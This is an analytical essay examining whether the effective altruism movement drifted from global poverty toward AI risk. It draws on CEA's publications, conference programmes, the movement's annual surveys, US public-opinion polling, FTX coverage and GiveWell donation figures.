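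The book was promoted heavily, with articles by or about MacAskill in the New York Times, the New Yorker, the Guardian, the BBC and TIME. Organisers of the movement's 2022 London conference emailed all attendees about the book and handed out bookmarks advertising it. One forum member wondered whether CEA would have done as much for a new book on farmed animals. Another replied that CEA would have promoted anything by one of the movement's founders.

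Émile Torres argued in Salon's *Selling "longtermism"* that the campaign offered the public a milder view than MacAskill held. The best evidence is a 2019 forum post in which MacAskill compared two definitions of longtermism. Under the weaker definition, a longtermist is particularly concerned that the long-run future goes well, while under the stronger one, this is what we should be most concerned about. MacAskill thought the stronger view was "probably right" but preferred the weaker definition because it appealed to policymakers and business leaders and would achieve most of what he wanted if the public accepted it.

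This shows that he chose his words partly for their effect. It is weaker evidence that he deceived readers, because he explained the choice on a public forum and because anyone who holds the stronger view also holds the weaker one he was asking readers to accept. Readers could still underestimate how much he thought followed from that weaker view.

Torres also pointed out that the book hardly mentions digital people, meaning conscious beings who would live in computer simulations. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves had estimated that the Milky Way could hold 10⁴⁵ of them, a number that makes the case for longtermism look much stronger. When a Reddit user asked about the omission, MacAskill said the topic was really important but he had run out of space. Torres guessed that he feared it would sound "too crazy-weird". That may be right, but it concerns how MacAskill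 promoted longtermism, not whether he hid an interest in AI behind poverty. Torres wrote in Salon that the movement began with poverty and that a growing number of members later shifted focus, which is closer to mission drift than to bait and switch.

### The 2018 handbook

In 2018 CEA released a second edition of its *Effective Altruism Handbook*, a collection of essays and talks (CEA 2018). Max Dalton, who compiled it with Stefan Schubert and later ran CEA, hoped it would become a reference point for newcomers and that local groups would share it with their members.

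One reader calculated that AI took up 45.7% of the pages about particular causes. Another, Catherine Low, noticed that more than half of the article on poverty, and of the one on animals, explained why people might not choose to work on those causes. Yet only 16% of respondents to the movement's annual survey had named AI as their top cause. Among respondents who worked full-time for nonprofits, 11% had chosen AI and 44% poverty.

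Another member defended the emphasis with a different count, of staff at 17 organisations that had posted updates in the movement's newsletter. Of the 189 staff, 66% worked for organisations focused mainly on the far future, 22% for those focused on poverty and 12% for those focused on animals. The count put all 21 of Open Philanthropy's staff under the far future, although the funder had given more to global health than to any other cause. Moving them to poverty would still leave more than half of the staff under the far future. But the newsletter was a poor way to find people who worked on poverty because, as one reply pointed out, an effective altruist at Oxfam or in a government department would have no reason to post updates there.

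The two sides disagreed about whether an introduction should reflect the views of everyone who identifies with a movement or those of the people who work in its organisations. The member who counted staff thought the most involved people prioritised AI because they had better access to the arguments. If that is true, newcomers would benefit from hearing those arguments early. But the organisations' staff had partly selected each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

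Dalton apologised and said CEA had not meant to push AI safety as the only thing to work on. He gave two reasons for the balance. First, AI risk was unusual and easy to misunderstand, so it needed more explanation. Second, the articles on poverty, animals and the long-term future followed a common plan that ended with reasons to choose another cause, but the separate articles on AI, mostly adapted from conference talks, did not. As a result, readers met objections to poverty work more often than objections to AI work.

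CEA admits in *Mistakes we've made*, a list last updated in January 2024, that the handbook "actually represented the views of some of CEA's staff". CEA edited the second edition to make clearer whose project it was, and consulted more widely for the next edition.

Aaron Gertler, who turned CEA's introductory course into the third edition, counted three near-term sections, four longtermist ones and one neutral one. A critic replied that many of the near-term readings were about general ideas such as triage, whereas the longtermist readings argued for particular causes. Gertler answered that the general readings used mostly present-day examples, and that the two groups he had taught discussed almost nothing else in their first three weeks.

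### Websites and reading lists

CEA's website for the movement, effectivealtruism.org, had a more obvious imbalance. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on its home page covered several longtermist causes but not global poverty, which was members' favourite cause at the time. A critic found that the list had at least three articles on AI and other longtermist subjects, all above the only article on animals.

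Dalton said staff had hardly had time to update the site, so the list mostly reflected decisions from 2017. Neglect probably explains why the list lasted so long, but not why poverty was missing to begin with. CEA broadened the site's content from March 2021, after the critic raised the problem, and redesigned it in 2022.

CEA's In-Depth Program, for people who already knew the basics, had a similar emphasis. CEA concedes that from early 2021 until 2022 the program covered AI safety and pandemics but gave less attention to global health and animals. Michael Plant, a philosopher, complained that longtermism took up three of the five sections on causes in the eight-week introductory course, the main way into the movement for students. Someone who taught the online version reported that many participants had raised the lack of compulsory reading on poverty and global health.

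Some of this was deliberate. In a forum comment in December 2019, Dalton wrote that CEA had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways" and that it was reasonable to be suspicious of its priorities. In 2022 he explained that when CEA had to divide space between causes, such as in the handbook, it tried to represent the views of people who had thought hard about priorities rather than those of everyone who filled in the survey. His best guess was that 70–80% of such people favoured longtermist or existential risk work, though he later said the figure should be closer to 60%.

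A forum member who was strongly longtermist himself thought this method was biased, because people who spend years comparing causes are likely to be those who find the comparison hard and who like unusual answers. Someone who heard of effective altruism in 2013, decided that poverty was plainly important and went to work on it would probably not count as an expert. Dalton agreed that any such survey would be hard to design, but preferred it to relying on his staff's opinions.

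CEA can fairly be criticised for a lack of candour, because it presented its staff's outlook as the whole movement's. But it did not hide AI behind poverty, since in 2019 the movement's home page featured AI and left out poverty. People who came in through Singer's books, a Giving What We Can pledge or a talk about bed nets had been introduced to the movement differently, and they are the ones who could reasonably feel misled when they reached the website.

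### Conference programmes

Savoie counted 3 hours of talks on global poverty, 4.5 on animals and 11.5 on existential risk at the 2018 Effective Altruism Global, the main conference. He left out general talks that could have applied to any cause, though he thought many of them were really about existential risk.

The CEA employee who chose the speakers answered with her own breakdown of the same year:

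| Subject | Share of talks in 2018 |
|---|---|
| AI and other catastrophic risks | 25% |
| Animals | 21% |
| The movement itself and rational thinking | 18% |
| Global health and development | 14% |
| Government and policy | 7% |
| Other | 14% |

Part of the difference is that she counted every talk. Counting only the three main causes, catastrophic risk had 42% of her talks and 61% of Savoie's hours, so they must also have labelled some talks differently. They hardly disagreed about poverty, which had 14% of her talks and 16% of Savoie's hours, a low share for the cause that members rated highest.

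Savoie argued that an imbalance like this reinforces itself. He said many of the people he considered leaders in poverty work no longer attended, so others who cared about poverty had less reason to go. After a few years, organisers could survey those who still came and find that they favoured existential risk. The same could have happened at the Leaders Forum, a meeting that CEA ran from 2016. CEA acknowledges that over time it disproportionately invited people from organisations that worked on catastrophic risks or had a longtermist outlook, and that it should have stopped using the name "Leaders Forum".

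The organisers neglected animals as well as poverty. The conference's material on animals was weak in 2015 and 2016 because none of the organisers worked on the subject and they did not get good advice. CEA also sent marketing emails for the 2016 conference that it now considers dishonest, with false deadlines and other people's names as senders. The emails misled people about tickets, not causes, but they are a reason not to assume that CEA's early staff were always scrupulous about persuasion.

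CEA began consulting outside advisers on speakers in 2017 and had about 25 of them by 2018. In explaining its principles-first approach, CEA says it judges conference applicants by how well they understand and apply the movement's principles, and accepts people who work on unusual causes if they can make a case for those causes.

### What members put first

The annual EA Survey is the best evidence of members' opinions, though it covers only those who choose to answer. Its organisers have changed the questions, especially between 2017 and 2018, so small differences between years mean little.

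| Survey | Causes that members favoured |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Global poverty, by a clear margin |
| 2019 | Global poverty as a single cause, but the long-term future when members had to pick one broad area |
| 2020 | Poverty lower than in 2015, AI and animals higher |
| 2022 | Poverty and AI about equal, with pandemics close behind |
| 2024 | AI and poverty about equal, with pandemics and animals next |

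The 2019 results support both sides of the argument about drift. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, members could give several causes top priority, and more gave it to poverty than to any other cause. Climate change came second and AI third. But when the same people had to choose one broad area, 41% picked the long-term future and catastrophic risk, more than picked poverty. The first question split the support of people who worried about AI, pandemics and nuclear war among several causes, and the second combined it.

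About 3,000 people answered the EA Survey in 2022. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports that 64% of them gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause and 47% to a near-term one such as poverty. The figures add up to more than 100% because 26% gave both kinds the same top score, so many members did not favor one kind over the other.

By 2024, 35% of survey respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Rethink Priorities, which now analyses the survey, also noted in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that at least half of respondents thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources. Support for prioritising AI risk had risen in each survey since 2015, but poverty remained one of the two most popular causes.

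Longtermism only partly explains members' support for AI as a cause. Between 2022 and 2024 the average rating for AI rose, while agreement that the long-term future matters most fell very slightly. In 2022, 46% agreed with that statement and 37% disagreed. Members who agree are still much more likely to favour AI, but the recent rise is probably due more to AI's progress than to MacAskill's book.

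The members who were most involved had different priorities from the rest:

| Priorities | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Gave their top rating only to longtermist causes (2022) | 26% | 47% |
| Gave their top rating only to near-term causes (2022) | 31% | 13% |
| Share of the movement's resources they would give to longtermist causes (2024) | 30% | 39% |
| Share they would give to people in need now (2024) | 46% | 30% |

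Respondents who rated themselves highly engaged leaned towards AI and similar risks, but in 2024 even they would have spent about three fifths of the movement's resources on other causes.

The pattern by length of involvement is similar but less clear. In the surveys up to 2020, newcomers favoured near-term causes more, on average, than longer-standing members did. Successive groups of newcomers also became more longtermist, with a large jump between 2015 and 2018. In 2015, however, every group strongly favoured near-term causes, regardless of when its members had joined. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that most committed members were already devoted to AI and only the public thought otherwise. A small group of leaders could still have held a different view, because a dozen people would barely affect the results of a survey of hundreds or thousands.

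Leaders did differ from members by 2019. Elsey and Moss compared the funding preferences of people at that year's Leaders Forum with those of about 600 members surveyed in the winter of 2023–24. Leaders wanted to give more to AI and other existential risks and less to global health, though part of the gap must come from who was invited to the forum. Members themselves wanted global health to get a smaller share than the movement was estimated to have spent on it in 2019.

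### Persuasion, departure or different routes in

Committed members could be more concerned about AI than new ones because the movement changed their minds, because people who disagreed left, or because the people who become most involved were different from the start. Critics usually assume the first, but departures alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose 100 people join, of whom 60 care most about poverty and 40 about AI, and nobody changes their mind. If half of the poverty supporters and a fifth of the AI supporters leave, 30 and 32 remain, so support for AI rises from 40% to 52%.

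In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they favoured when they first got involved. Of those who had changed, 57% had started with global poverty, so nearly a quarter of all respondents had moved away from it. A little over half of those who had changed now favoured the long-term future. Among people who had moved away from global poverty, AI was the most common new priority, but most had chosen other causes.

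Rethink Charity also found that the changes ran mostly in one direction. Among members who chose poverty as their one broad cause, 84% had never changed causes, compared with 45% of those who chose the long-term future. That 45% presumably came into the movement already concerned about the long-term future. Persuasion therefore explains much of the support for AI and similar causes, but far from all of it.

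Members' choices also varied with how they had come to the movement. People who had found effective altruism through The Life You Can Save, Singer's organisation, were 16 percentage points more likely to choose poverty as a cause, after allowing for other differences. The figure for Giving What We Can was 10 points. Members of LessWrong, the rationalist forum, were about 20 points more likely to choose the long-term future, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. These figures are uncertain, and the model explained only about 15% of the variation in members' choices. 80,000 Hours may have persuaded the people it coached, or it may have attracted and accepted people who already agreed with it.

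Differences over causes also drove some people away. Among respondents in 2019 who explained why their interest in the movement had fallen over the past year, a mismatch in cause preferences was the second most common reason. One forum member said he knew many people who had lost interest as the movement replaced concrete help with what they saw as speculation. David Moss, who works on the survey, agreed that departures could account for part of the pattern. But the survey misses most people who have left, so it can't show how many there were.

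In 2020 Moss found that engagement predicted members' priorities better than time in the movement did. At the same level of engagement, people who had joined years earlier had much the same priorities as recent arrivals. The clearest exception was the most engaged group, where support for near-term causes fell sharply with time in the movement among people who had joined since 2016. He said this was roughly what he would expect if supporters of near-term causes were leaving, though it would be odd for that to happen only among the most engaged.

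The measure of engagement may be skewed. A commenter on the 2022 results argued that people in the movement tend to think of engagement as working for its organisations, so a committed donor or a health ministry official looks less engaged than an AI safety researcher. If so, the gap between casual and committed members partly reflects where the jobs are. Another commenter said that 80,000 Hours promoted careers in AI safety and listed more and more of them on its job board, and that people can find work in global health without the movement's help.

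The surveys can show that persuasion, departures and different routes into the movement all played some part. They can't measure each one, because different people answer each year. Researchers would need to follow the same newcomers for several years, including those who left. As a partial substitute, Moss suggested estimating how many supporters of near-term causes should have changed their minds by a given year, then checking whether fewer remain in the survey than that estimate predicts. A shortfall would suggest that some had left.

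Even a good measure of persuasion would not show whether the persuasion was fair. A member who was convinced by reading the arguments would give the same survey answer as one who deferred to admired colleagues or noticed where the grants and jobs were. Rethink Charity's respondents who changed cause were on average four years younger than those who did not. This fits several explanations, since younger people tend to have less settled opinions and more reason to care about getting a job.

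In the 2023–24 survey, respondents said the movement's principles had done more to draw them in than its specific causes. Asked whether they would still have joined if it had done little on the cause that interested them most at the time, 57% thought they probably or certainly would have, while 32% thought it more likely that they would not. If the movement later moved away from that cause, these members lost their main reason for joining. Their share of everyone who joined is probably higher than 32%, because people who left over causes were unlikely to answer the survey.

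### Recruiting students

In 2026 The Harvard Salient accused the movement of buying its way into universities. It described paid organisers as "pretend-students" who attend classes, look for friendly professors and help them put the movement's material into popular courses. It also said national organisations use jobs and mentoring to reward students who accept their ideas.

The magazine asked the two co-presidents of the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), which works with student groups, for comment. Sarah Bluhm said that students choose their own officers and programmes and that no NEST role involves attending classes. Matt Reardon said that organisers sometimes invite speakers, arrange food and meet students individually, and that he would not object if they attended classes where they were welcome. The magazine called this double-speak, but the two answers are compatible, since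 a paid adviser can book a speaker for a group that students run. Neither answer supports the claim that organisers pose as students. The answers do confirm that salaried adults do a lot of the work, which students joining an undergraduate society might want to know.

Steven Pinker, one of the Harvard group's faculty advisers, said that he knew of no ideological test for its fellowships, but that he was not involved in its decisions. He also said he would step down if he thought the group was more focused on longtermism and "AI doomerism" than on effective giving. Since Pinker has long complained about the movement's emphasis on AI, his role as an adviser is mild evidence that the group does not present itself as mainly about AI, but it is not evidence of what members go on to believe.

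Kairos, another organisation named in the article, has helped to start more than 50 student groups and offers their organisers career opportunities at AI safety organisations. This is an ordinary way to recruit, and students who answer such an advertisement know it is about AI. A general group that promises help with "impact" and then directs its best members towards AI is easier to criticise.

CEA's own past practice is better evidence of that. In 2018 it began offering Community Building Grants, which paid people to run local groups. At the end of a group's first year, CEA judged it mainly by how many members had applied for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas and reached at least the interview stage. It based the list of acceptable roles on the career paths that 80,000 Hours recommended, most of which were longtermist. An organiser could run discussions on malaria all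 year and get little credit for it. Savoie complained at the time that most members would assume local groups received similar support whatever their focus. Dalton said that by 2022 CEA no longer used these criteria and instead judged whether people were thinking carefully and open-mindedly about how to help others.

CEA's recent growth shows that it is trying hard to expand. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, against a target of 7.5–10%. CEA revived several university groups, including the one at Stanford, and held its largest ever Effective Altruism Global without lowering the standard for admission. The share of visitors to effectivealtruism.org who signed up for its newsletter rose from 0.6% to 2.6%. CEA achieved this growth while increasing overall spending by only 0.4% on a comparable basis, though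 that figure leaves out organisations such as NEST and Kairos.

The growth followed two years of moderate decline, which makes the magazine's word "meteoric" hard to justify. If engagement had fallen by 10% in each of those years, for example, an increase of 20–25% would only have returned it to about its 2022 level. CEA is reaching more people again, but the figures are broken down by level of involvement and not by cause, so they don't show whether those people came for malaria nets or for AI, or what the organiser at their first meeting talked about.

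## What the public thinks and whether poverty charities suffered

Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism, so few can have turned against it because of AI. The evidence comes from surveys of the US public by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also analyses the movement's own annual survey. It ran them in April 2022 and, for a project called Pulse, in 2024 and 2025. Rethink Priorities notes that researchers knew little about public attitudes to giving that focuses on cost-effectiveness, even though Americans gave half a trillion dollars to charity in 2023.

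The researchers adjusted their results to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, income, education and party. They estimated both how many people would claim to have heard of effective altruism and how many really had:

| Survey | Respondents | Claimed to have heard of it | Probably had | Clearly had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | – | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
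| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

### How the researchers caught false claims

Respondents first picked the terms they had heard of from a list. In 2024 and 2025 the list included "Globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers had made up, and 8% of people picked it. So many of the 12% who picked "effective altruism" had probably just recognised the two words. Fewer people picked "longtermism" (5%) than the invented term.

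People who picked "effective altruism" then said whether they had at least a basic understanding of it, and those who said yes explained it in their own words. The researchers judged these explanations by two standards. An explanation met the stricter standard if it clearly referred to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, to someone associated with the movement, or to a scandal. Explanations that only alluded to the core ideas met the looser standard. Copied or lightly reworded definitions did not count.

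Even the stricter standard wrongly counts some people as familiar with effective altruism, because anyone can guess that it means helping others effectively. Some respondents in 2022 probably looked the term up. That year's list included an obscure term, "gastronomic realism". Only 2.8% of the sample claimed to know it, but 10.4% of those who met the stricter standard for effective altruism did. The researchers concluded that their estimates were probably too high.

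The later surveys discarded copied definitions, which may be one reason their estimates are so much lower. The table is therefore poor evidence that people forgot about the movement after 2022. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and David Moss, 2024) reports that awareness does not seem to have risen reliably since FTX collapsed either.

*Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and David Moss, 2025) found that men were two to three times as likely as women to have heard of effective altruism, and that awareness was highest among people aged 25–45 and rose with income and education. Separate research by Rethink Priorities suggested that more than 10% of students at elite American universities might know of it. So although only a small share of the public knows of effective altruism, awareness can be much higher among the people charities and AI companies want to reach.

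### What people who knew the movement thought of it

In 2025, 65–70% of people who had heard of effective altruism viewed it at least slightly favourably and 20–28% viewed it unfavourably, depending on which standard the researchers used. If 1–2% of the about 265 million adults in the United States knew the movement, roughly 0.5–1.5 million had a bad opinion of it.

The researchers found no reliable change in opinion between the two years, though the 2024 figures looked worse. Only 39 respondents met the stricter standard in 2024. Of these, 51% (20 people) were favourable and 38% were unfavourable, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

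Under the looser standard, 70% were favourable and 22% unfavourable in 2024. One reader asked why the report did not say that people seemed to like effective altruism less the more they knew about it. Moss answered that the two standards measured how sure the researchers were that someone had encountered effective altruism, not how well that person understood it, so someone could give a specific but badly mistaken account and still meet the stricter standard. He added that people who mentioned FTX automatically met the stricter standard, which made that group especially likely to include people who knew about the scandal.

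### The effect of FTX

In 2024 nine respondents mentioned FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine had a negative opinion of the movement. The percentages imply that 15 of the 39 people who met the stricter standard were unfavourable, so these nine made up most of the unfavourable group. Among the other 30 people, 67% (20) were favourable and 20% (6) were unfavourable, which is close to the 2025 result.

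This suggests that FTX did more than AI to damage the movement's reputation, at least up to 2024. Even if AI had put off all six of the other critics, more people would have mentioned FTX. But the researchers asked what effective altruism was, not why people disliked it, so someone who wrote about FTX may also have disliked the interest in AI.

In 2025 the researchers found that, among people who met the stricter standard for knowing about effective altruism, those who had heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. Under the looser standard, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Both differences were statistically significant, even though the groups were small.

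These comparisons do not prove that learning about FTX lowers people's opinion of the movement. Jamie E, who ran the analysis, warned that some critics may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal. Someone who already knew it through a friend's donations might hear about FTX and still think well of it. People who follow business news may also see more criticism of the movement in general, including its views on AI, which could lower their ratings even if FTX did not matter to them.

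More people had heard of FTX than of effective altruism, but awareness of FTX was falling. In 2025, 16% of adults said they had heard of FTX, down 3 percentage points from the year before, and 20% said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, down 2 points. Only 1–2% said they had heard of MacAskill, about the same share as for a person the researchers had made up. Recognition of OpenAI rose 7 points to 62%. Few of those people can have connected it with effective altruism, since hardly any of them had heard of the movement.

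### What people thought when the description mentioned AI

At the end of both Pulse surveys, people who had not heard of effective altruism read a short description, according to which effective altruists use reasoning and evidence to find the best ways of doing good, for example by assessing how much charities achieve per dollar. The description ended with the causes they mostly support: global poverty, factory farming, "or risks to the long term future, such as artificial intelligence".

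In 2025, 57% of these people responded positively, 36% were neutral and 7% responded negatively. The mention of AI evidently did not repel most of them, but it came at the end, after an example about charities, and some may have given it little thought. Respondents also did not read a description that presented AI as the movement's main concern, which critics say it now is.

Responses had been more favourable in 2024, when 64% were positive and 9% negative. The fall was largest among Republicans, older people and people with less education. The positive share fell from 59% to 50% among Republicans and from 73% to 67% among Democrats. The wording was the same in both years, so the mention of AI could explain the change only if people's feelings about AI had changed. The 2025 survey also followed President Trump's inauguration and his first cuts to foreign aid, which may have made Republicans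 less favourable towards a movement that helps people abroad.

Rethink Priorities also asked about half of the 2025 sample whether they supported or opposed donations to each of ten causes, on a scale from −3 to +3. Jacomassi's *Which charitable causes do U.S. adults care most about?* reports that cancer research scored highest at 2.4, while AI risk and nuclear weapons tied for lowest at 1.1. So people mildly approved of donations to reduce AI risk, but supported donations to the other eight causes more. The other half of the sample ranked nuclear weapons fourth of the ten causes in importance, so the low score for donations did not mean that people thought the issue unimportant. The researchers suspect that people do not know what a donor could do about nuclear weapons, and the same may be true of AI.

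In early 2025, Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk fairly similarly but differed considerably over global health. The cause with the best evidence behind it was therefore more divisive than AI risk, which critics blamed for the movement's bad image. That may have changed since the Trump administration began attacking "doomers".

### How an experiment could isolate AI

To find out whether AI harms the movement's image, researchers would have to show different descriptions of the movement to randomly chosen groups. Half the sample could read about a movement that works on poverty and farmed animals, and the other half could read the same text with AI safety added. A second random split could decide who also reads a sentence about Bankman-Fried's fraud. Because the groups would otherwise be alike on average, any large difference between them would come from the added words. The design would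 also show whether mentioning AI harms the movement's image more among people who have just read about the fraud.

Another group could read that AI safety is the movement's top priority, since a passing mention is a weak test of what critics object to. Researchers should then ask participants how willing they would be to donate to a malaria charity that effective altruists recommend. Someone can find the movement odd and still trust its advice on malaria nets, and the charities would suffer only if that trust fell.

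By splitting about 5,600 people into two halves, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share who respond positively. They could not run the same test on people who already know the movement, because a sample of that size would include only about 56 to 112 of them. Moss agreed with a reader that surveys of narrower groups, such as people who work in technology or policy, would be valuable, but said they would need separate funding.

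### No poll of the movement since September 2026

The latest Pulse figures date from April 2025, about 17 months before the movement's greatest exposure. Effective altruism was then in what The New Republic describes as a brief spell in the background after FTX. Since then, a Pentagon post, a White House memo and hostile newspapers have introduced it to a much larger audience, and no pollster seems to have published a survey of what that audience thinks of it. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of Pulse, whose results could be compared with those of the first two.

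In October 2026 Singer wrote that the movement "enjoys majority support" among people familiar with its tenets, citing The Economist. The Pulse results agree, but they come from about a hundred people at most. All were interviewed before the dispute, so the results can't show whether the administration's attacks worked.

Recent polls about AI are only an indirect guide to what the public thinks of effective altruism. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in the autumn of 2026. In it, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Many people therefore share the worry that the administration attacks effective altruists for holding.

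People who fear AI might be grateful to effective altruists for the early warnings, or might blame the movement for its part in starting OpenAI and Anthropic. Republicans, who already liked the description of effective altruism least in 2025, are probably the most likely to adopt the administration's view of it. The movement could easily have become more popular with one party and less popular with the other, in which case a national average would show little change.

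### *The Altruists*

FTX returned to public attention on 19 November 2026 with *The Altruists*, an eight-part Netflix drama about Bankman-Fried and Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'The Altruists' dramatizes how a nerdy couple triggered a massive financial fraud* (2026), the writers invented much of the dialogue and the characters' feelings. The couple meet at a Wall Street firm and bond over effective altruism, which the reviewer calls a data-based philanthropic movement with the motto "earn to give", though 80,000 Hours stopped stressing that idea about a decade ago.

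The series blames the fraud mainly on the couple's relationship. According to The Daily Beast's *This Crypto-Bro Nightmare Is Your Next Netflix Obsession*, it shows each of them taking risks they probably would not have taken without the other. Sam starts Alameda with a promise to give away 99% of its profits, then steals the firm from a fellow effective altruist, his co-chief executive Tara MacAulay, whom the reviewer calls "an Effective Altruism godmother". Later the couple use $8 billion of FTX customers' money to cover Alameda's losses.

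The series also presents the couple as true believers, which TheWrap's *'The Altruists' Review* (2026) calls questionable given the court documents. If Bankman-Fried was sincere, viewers can blame the philosophy for encouraging him to gamble with other people's money, but if he used a respectable cause as cover, that reflects worse on him than on the cause. The New Republic favors the second account and says he more or less admitted it to a journalist after FTX failed. TheWrap's reviewer disliked the philosophy either way and called it "very smarmy".

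Nobody has measured how the series affected viewers' opinions. It could reverse the decline in awareness of FTX that the surveys recorded. A Prime Video documentary, *The Boy Who Stole Billions?*, followed on 30 November. The altruism reviewers describe is mostly a plan to get rich and give the money away, so viewers could come to distrust the movement without thinking about AI.

A Fortune column reported by ot.gr described the series premiere and Anthropic's stock market listing, which fell on the same day, as a double debut for effective altruism. It also said Bankman-Fried had used the movement's ideas to justify a fraudulent business. The effects of the fraud and the AI fortunes on public opinion will be hard to separate by comparing surveys from before and after that day. The next survey could at least ask respondents whether they had watched the series.

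### Whether donors left

If AI had made the movement's reputation toxic, GiveWell might have lost donors. Its income did fall between 2021 and 2023, but mostly because Open Philanthropy cut its support. Subtracting what Open Philanthropy gave to GiveWell's recommendations leaves a rough figure for everyone else:

- **2021:** $295 million
- **2023:** $255 million
- **2024:** $315 million
- **2025:** $516 million

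Other donors gave about 14% less in 2023 than in 2021. Reputation may explain some of that fall, but it is impossible to say how much is due to FTX and how much to AI. FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AI a subject of everyday conversation, so comparing giving before and after that month cannot separate the two effects.

The recovery since then is good evidence against lasting damage to GiveWell's total. It is weaker evidence about ordinary donors, because most of the increase in 2025 came from people who gave at least $1 million each. If a fifth of those who gave less than $10,000 had left in disgust, GiveWell would have lost around $6 million, or 1% of what it raised that year, which is too little to notice in the total. Counting the small donors in each year since 2021, and the share who gave again the next year, would be a much better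 test.

Cuts in government aid make the recovery harder to interpret. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and other rich countries reduced their aid. Some donors probably gave to GiveWell's charities because governments had stopped paying for similar work. If so, the increase is weak evidence of how people felt about effective altruism.

Public support for foreign aid remained fairly strong. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Echelon Insights Survey Commissioned by Rockefeller Foundation* (2026) reports that 54% of 2,000 US adults had a favourable view of American foreign aid in June 2026, a year after USAID closed, and that 90% supported aid to prevent disease outbreaks. The foundation supports foreign aid and presented the results as a rebuttal to its opponents, so the wording may have raised the figures, but it can't explain all of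 the 90% support.

In Pulse, however, the rated importance of global health and development fell more between 2024 and 2025 than that of any other cause, though the overall change was too small to be statistically reliable. Among Republicans it fell by a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, and Jacomassi suggests that the White House's cuts may have started to change opinion. The cuts could have increased donations by creating a visible need, while making some Republicans less interested in giving.

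Comparing GiveWell's charities with similar ones that have no connection to effective altruism would help with this problem. Doctors Without Borders, which 63% of Americans said they knew in 2025, also works on health in poor countries. If its donations grew as quickly as GiveWell's that year, the cuts would likely explain both increases. If Doctors Without Borders' donations grew much faster, GiveWell's connection to the movement might be holding it back.

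### Pledges and name recognition

Giving What We Can has more than 11,000 members, but a running total is a poor way to detect harm because it can grow even when recruitment falls. If 1,000 people joined one year and 500 the next, the total would still rise by 500 in the second year. Detecting damage from FTX or AI would require the number of new pledges each year and the number of people who stopped giving.

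Pledges are also a less direct measure of support for poverty work than when they covered only poverty charities, because a member who gives a tenth of their income to AI safety research now counts the same as one who spends it on malaria nets. The 50 or so known signatories with ties to Anthropic are under half a per cent of members, but they may account for a much larger share of the money.

The surveys show no clear sign that poverty charities became less well known. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Americans who said they had heard of GiveWell fell from 7.8% to 6%, and the share for Giving What We Can fell from 4.1% to under 3%. Open Philanthropy, the funder most closely connected to AI, rose from 3.6% to 4%. These changes are all small, and people can easily claim to know an organisation when they don't.

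The Humane League, an animal charity with ties to the movement, did surprisingly well in the 2024 survey. Moss agreed with readers that people had probably confused it with the Humane Society, the name of many local animal shelters. For Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, the researchers asked people who claimed to know the organisation to pick what it did from a list, and the recognition figures fell further.

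Obscurity protects GiveWell from the movement's controversies, because a donor who found it through a newspaper article on malaria nets and has never heard of effective altruism has no reason to leave over AI. But obscurity also greatly limits its donations. In 2025 it raised only about a tenth of one per cent of what Americans give to charity each year. GiveWell could probably gain far more from people who have never heard of it than it could lose to the movement's bad press.

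The very rich are much more likely than average to know about effective altruism and to have read about its disputes, and a few dozen of them supplied most of GiveWell's money in 2025. If a single billionaire were put off by AI, GiveWell could lose more than all its small donors give together. But a billionaire who made a fortune from AI might give for the first time, and several of the largest new pledges come from Anthropic.

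### Using or avoiding the name

Effective altruism has no official membership, so a charity can't formally leave it. Poverty organisations can only choose how to describe themselves, and they have made different choices.

Giving What We Can has stayed close to effective altruism. Its head, Sjir Hoeijmakers, attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026 and told AFP that effective altruism was "now a movement large enough that it's actually really influencing the world". Zachary Robinson of CEA said there that the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years. He cited attendance at the conference, which is a sign of enthusiasm among existing supporters rather than of public opinion.

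Singer, who founded The Life You Can Save, also defends the movement by name. Donations to the charities his organization recommends rose in 2025, so its association with effective altruism did not prevent growth, though aid cuts may also have contributed to the increase.

GiveWell is older than the term "effective altruism" and depends less on it. Rethink Priorities classifies GiveWell as related to the movement because of its methods, but stresses that this does not imply official affiliation or endorsement. Singer goes further and credits effective altruists with the lives that GiveWell's donors save. Many of those donors probably have no tie to the movement. If so, controversy about AI is unlikely to affect them, but their gifts are also weaker evidence of the movement's commitment to the poor.

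After FTX collapsed, some effective altruists discussed whether the name had become toxic enough to abandon. Moss thought abandoning it would have had huge downsides, even if it had been the right decision, and said surveys could help people decide. Because so few Americans know the name, a national survey gives little reason to drop it or to think it helps a charity raise money.

"Effective giving" is an alternative name that leaves out AI. In 2025, 21% of Americans said they had heard of it, nearly twice as many as for effective altruism, but the researchers suspect that most of them took the phrase literally and had never come across the movement. A charity evaluator could test the two names by sending the same appeal under each to a random half of its mailing list and comparing the donations.
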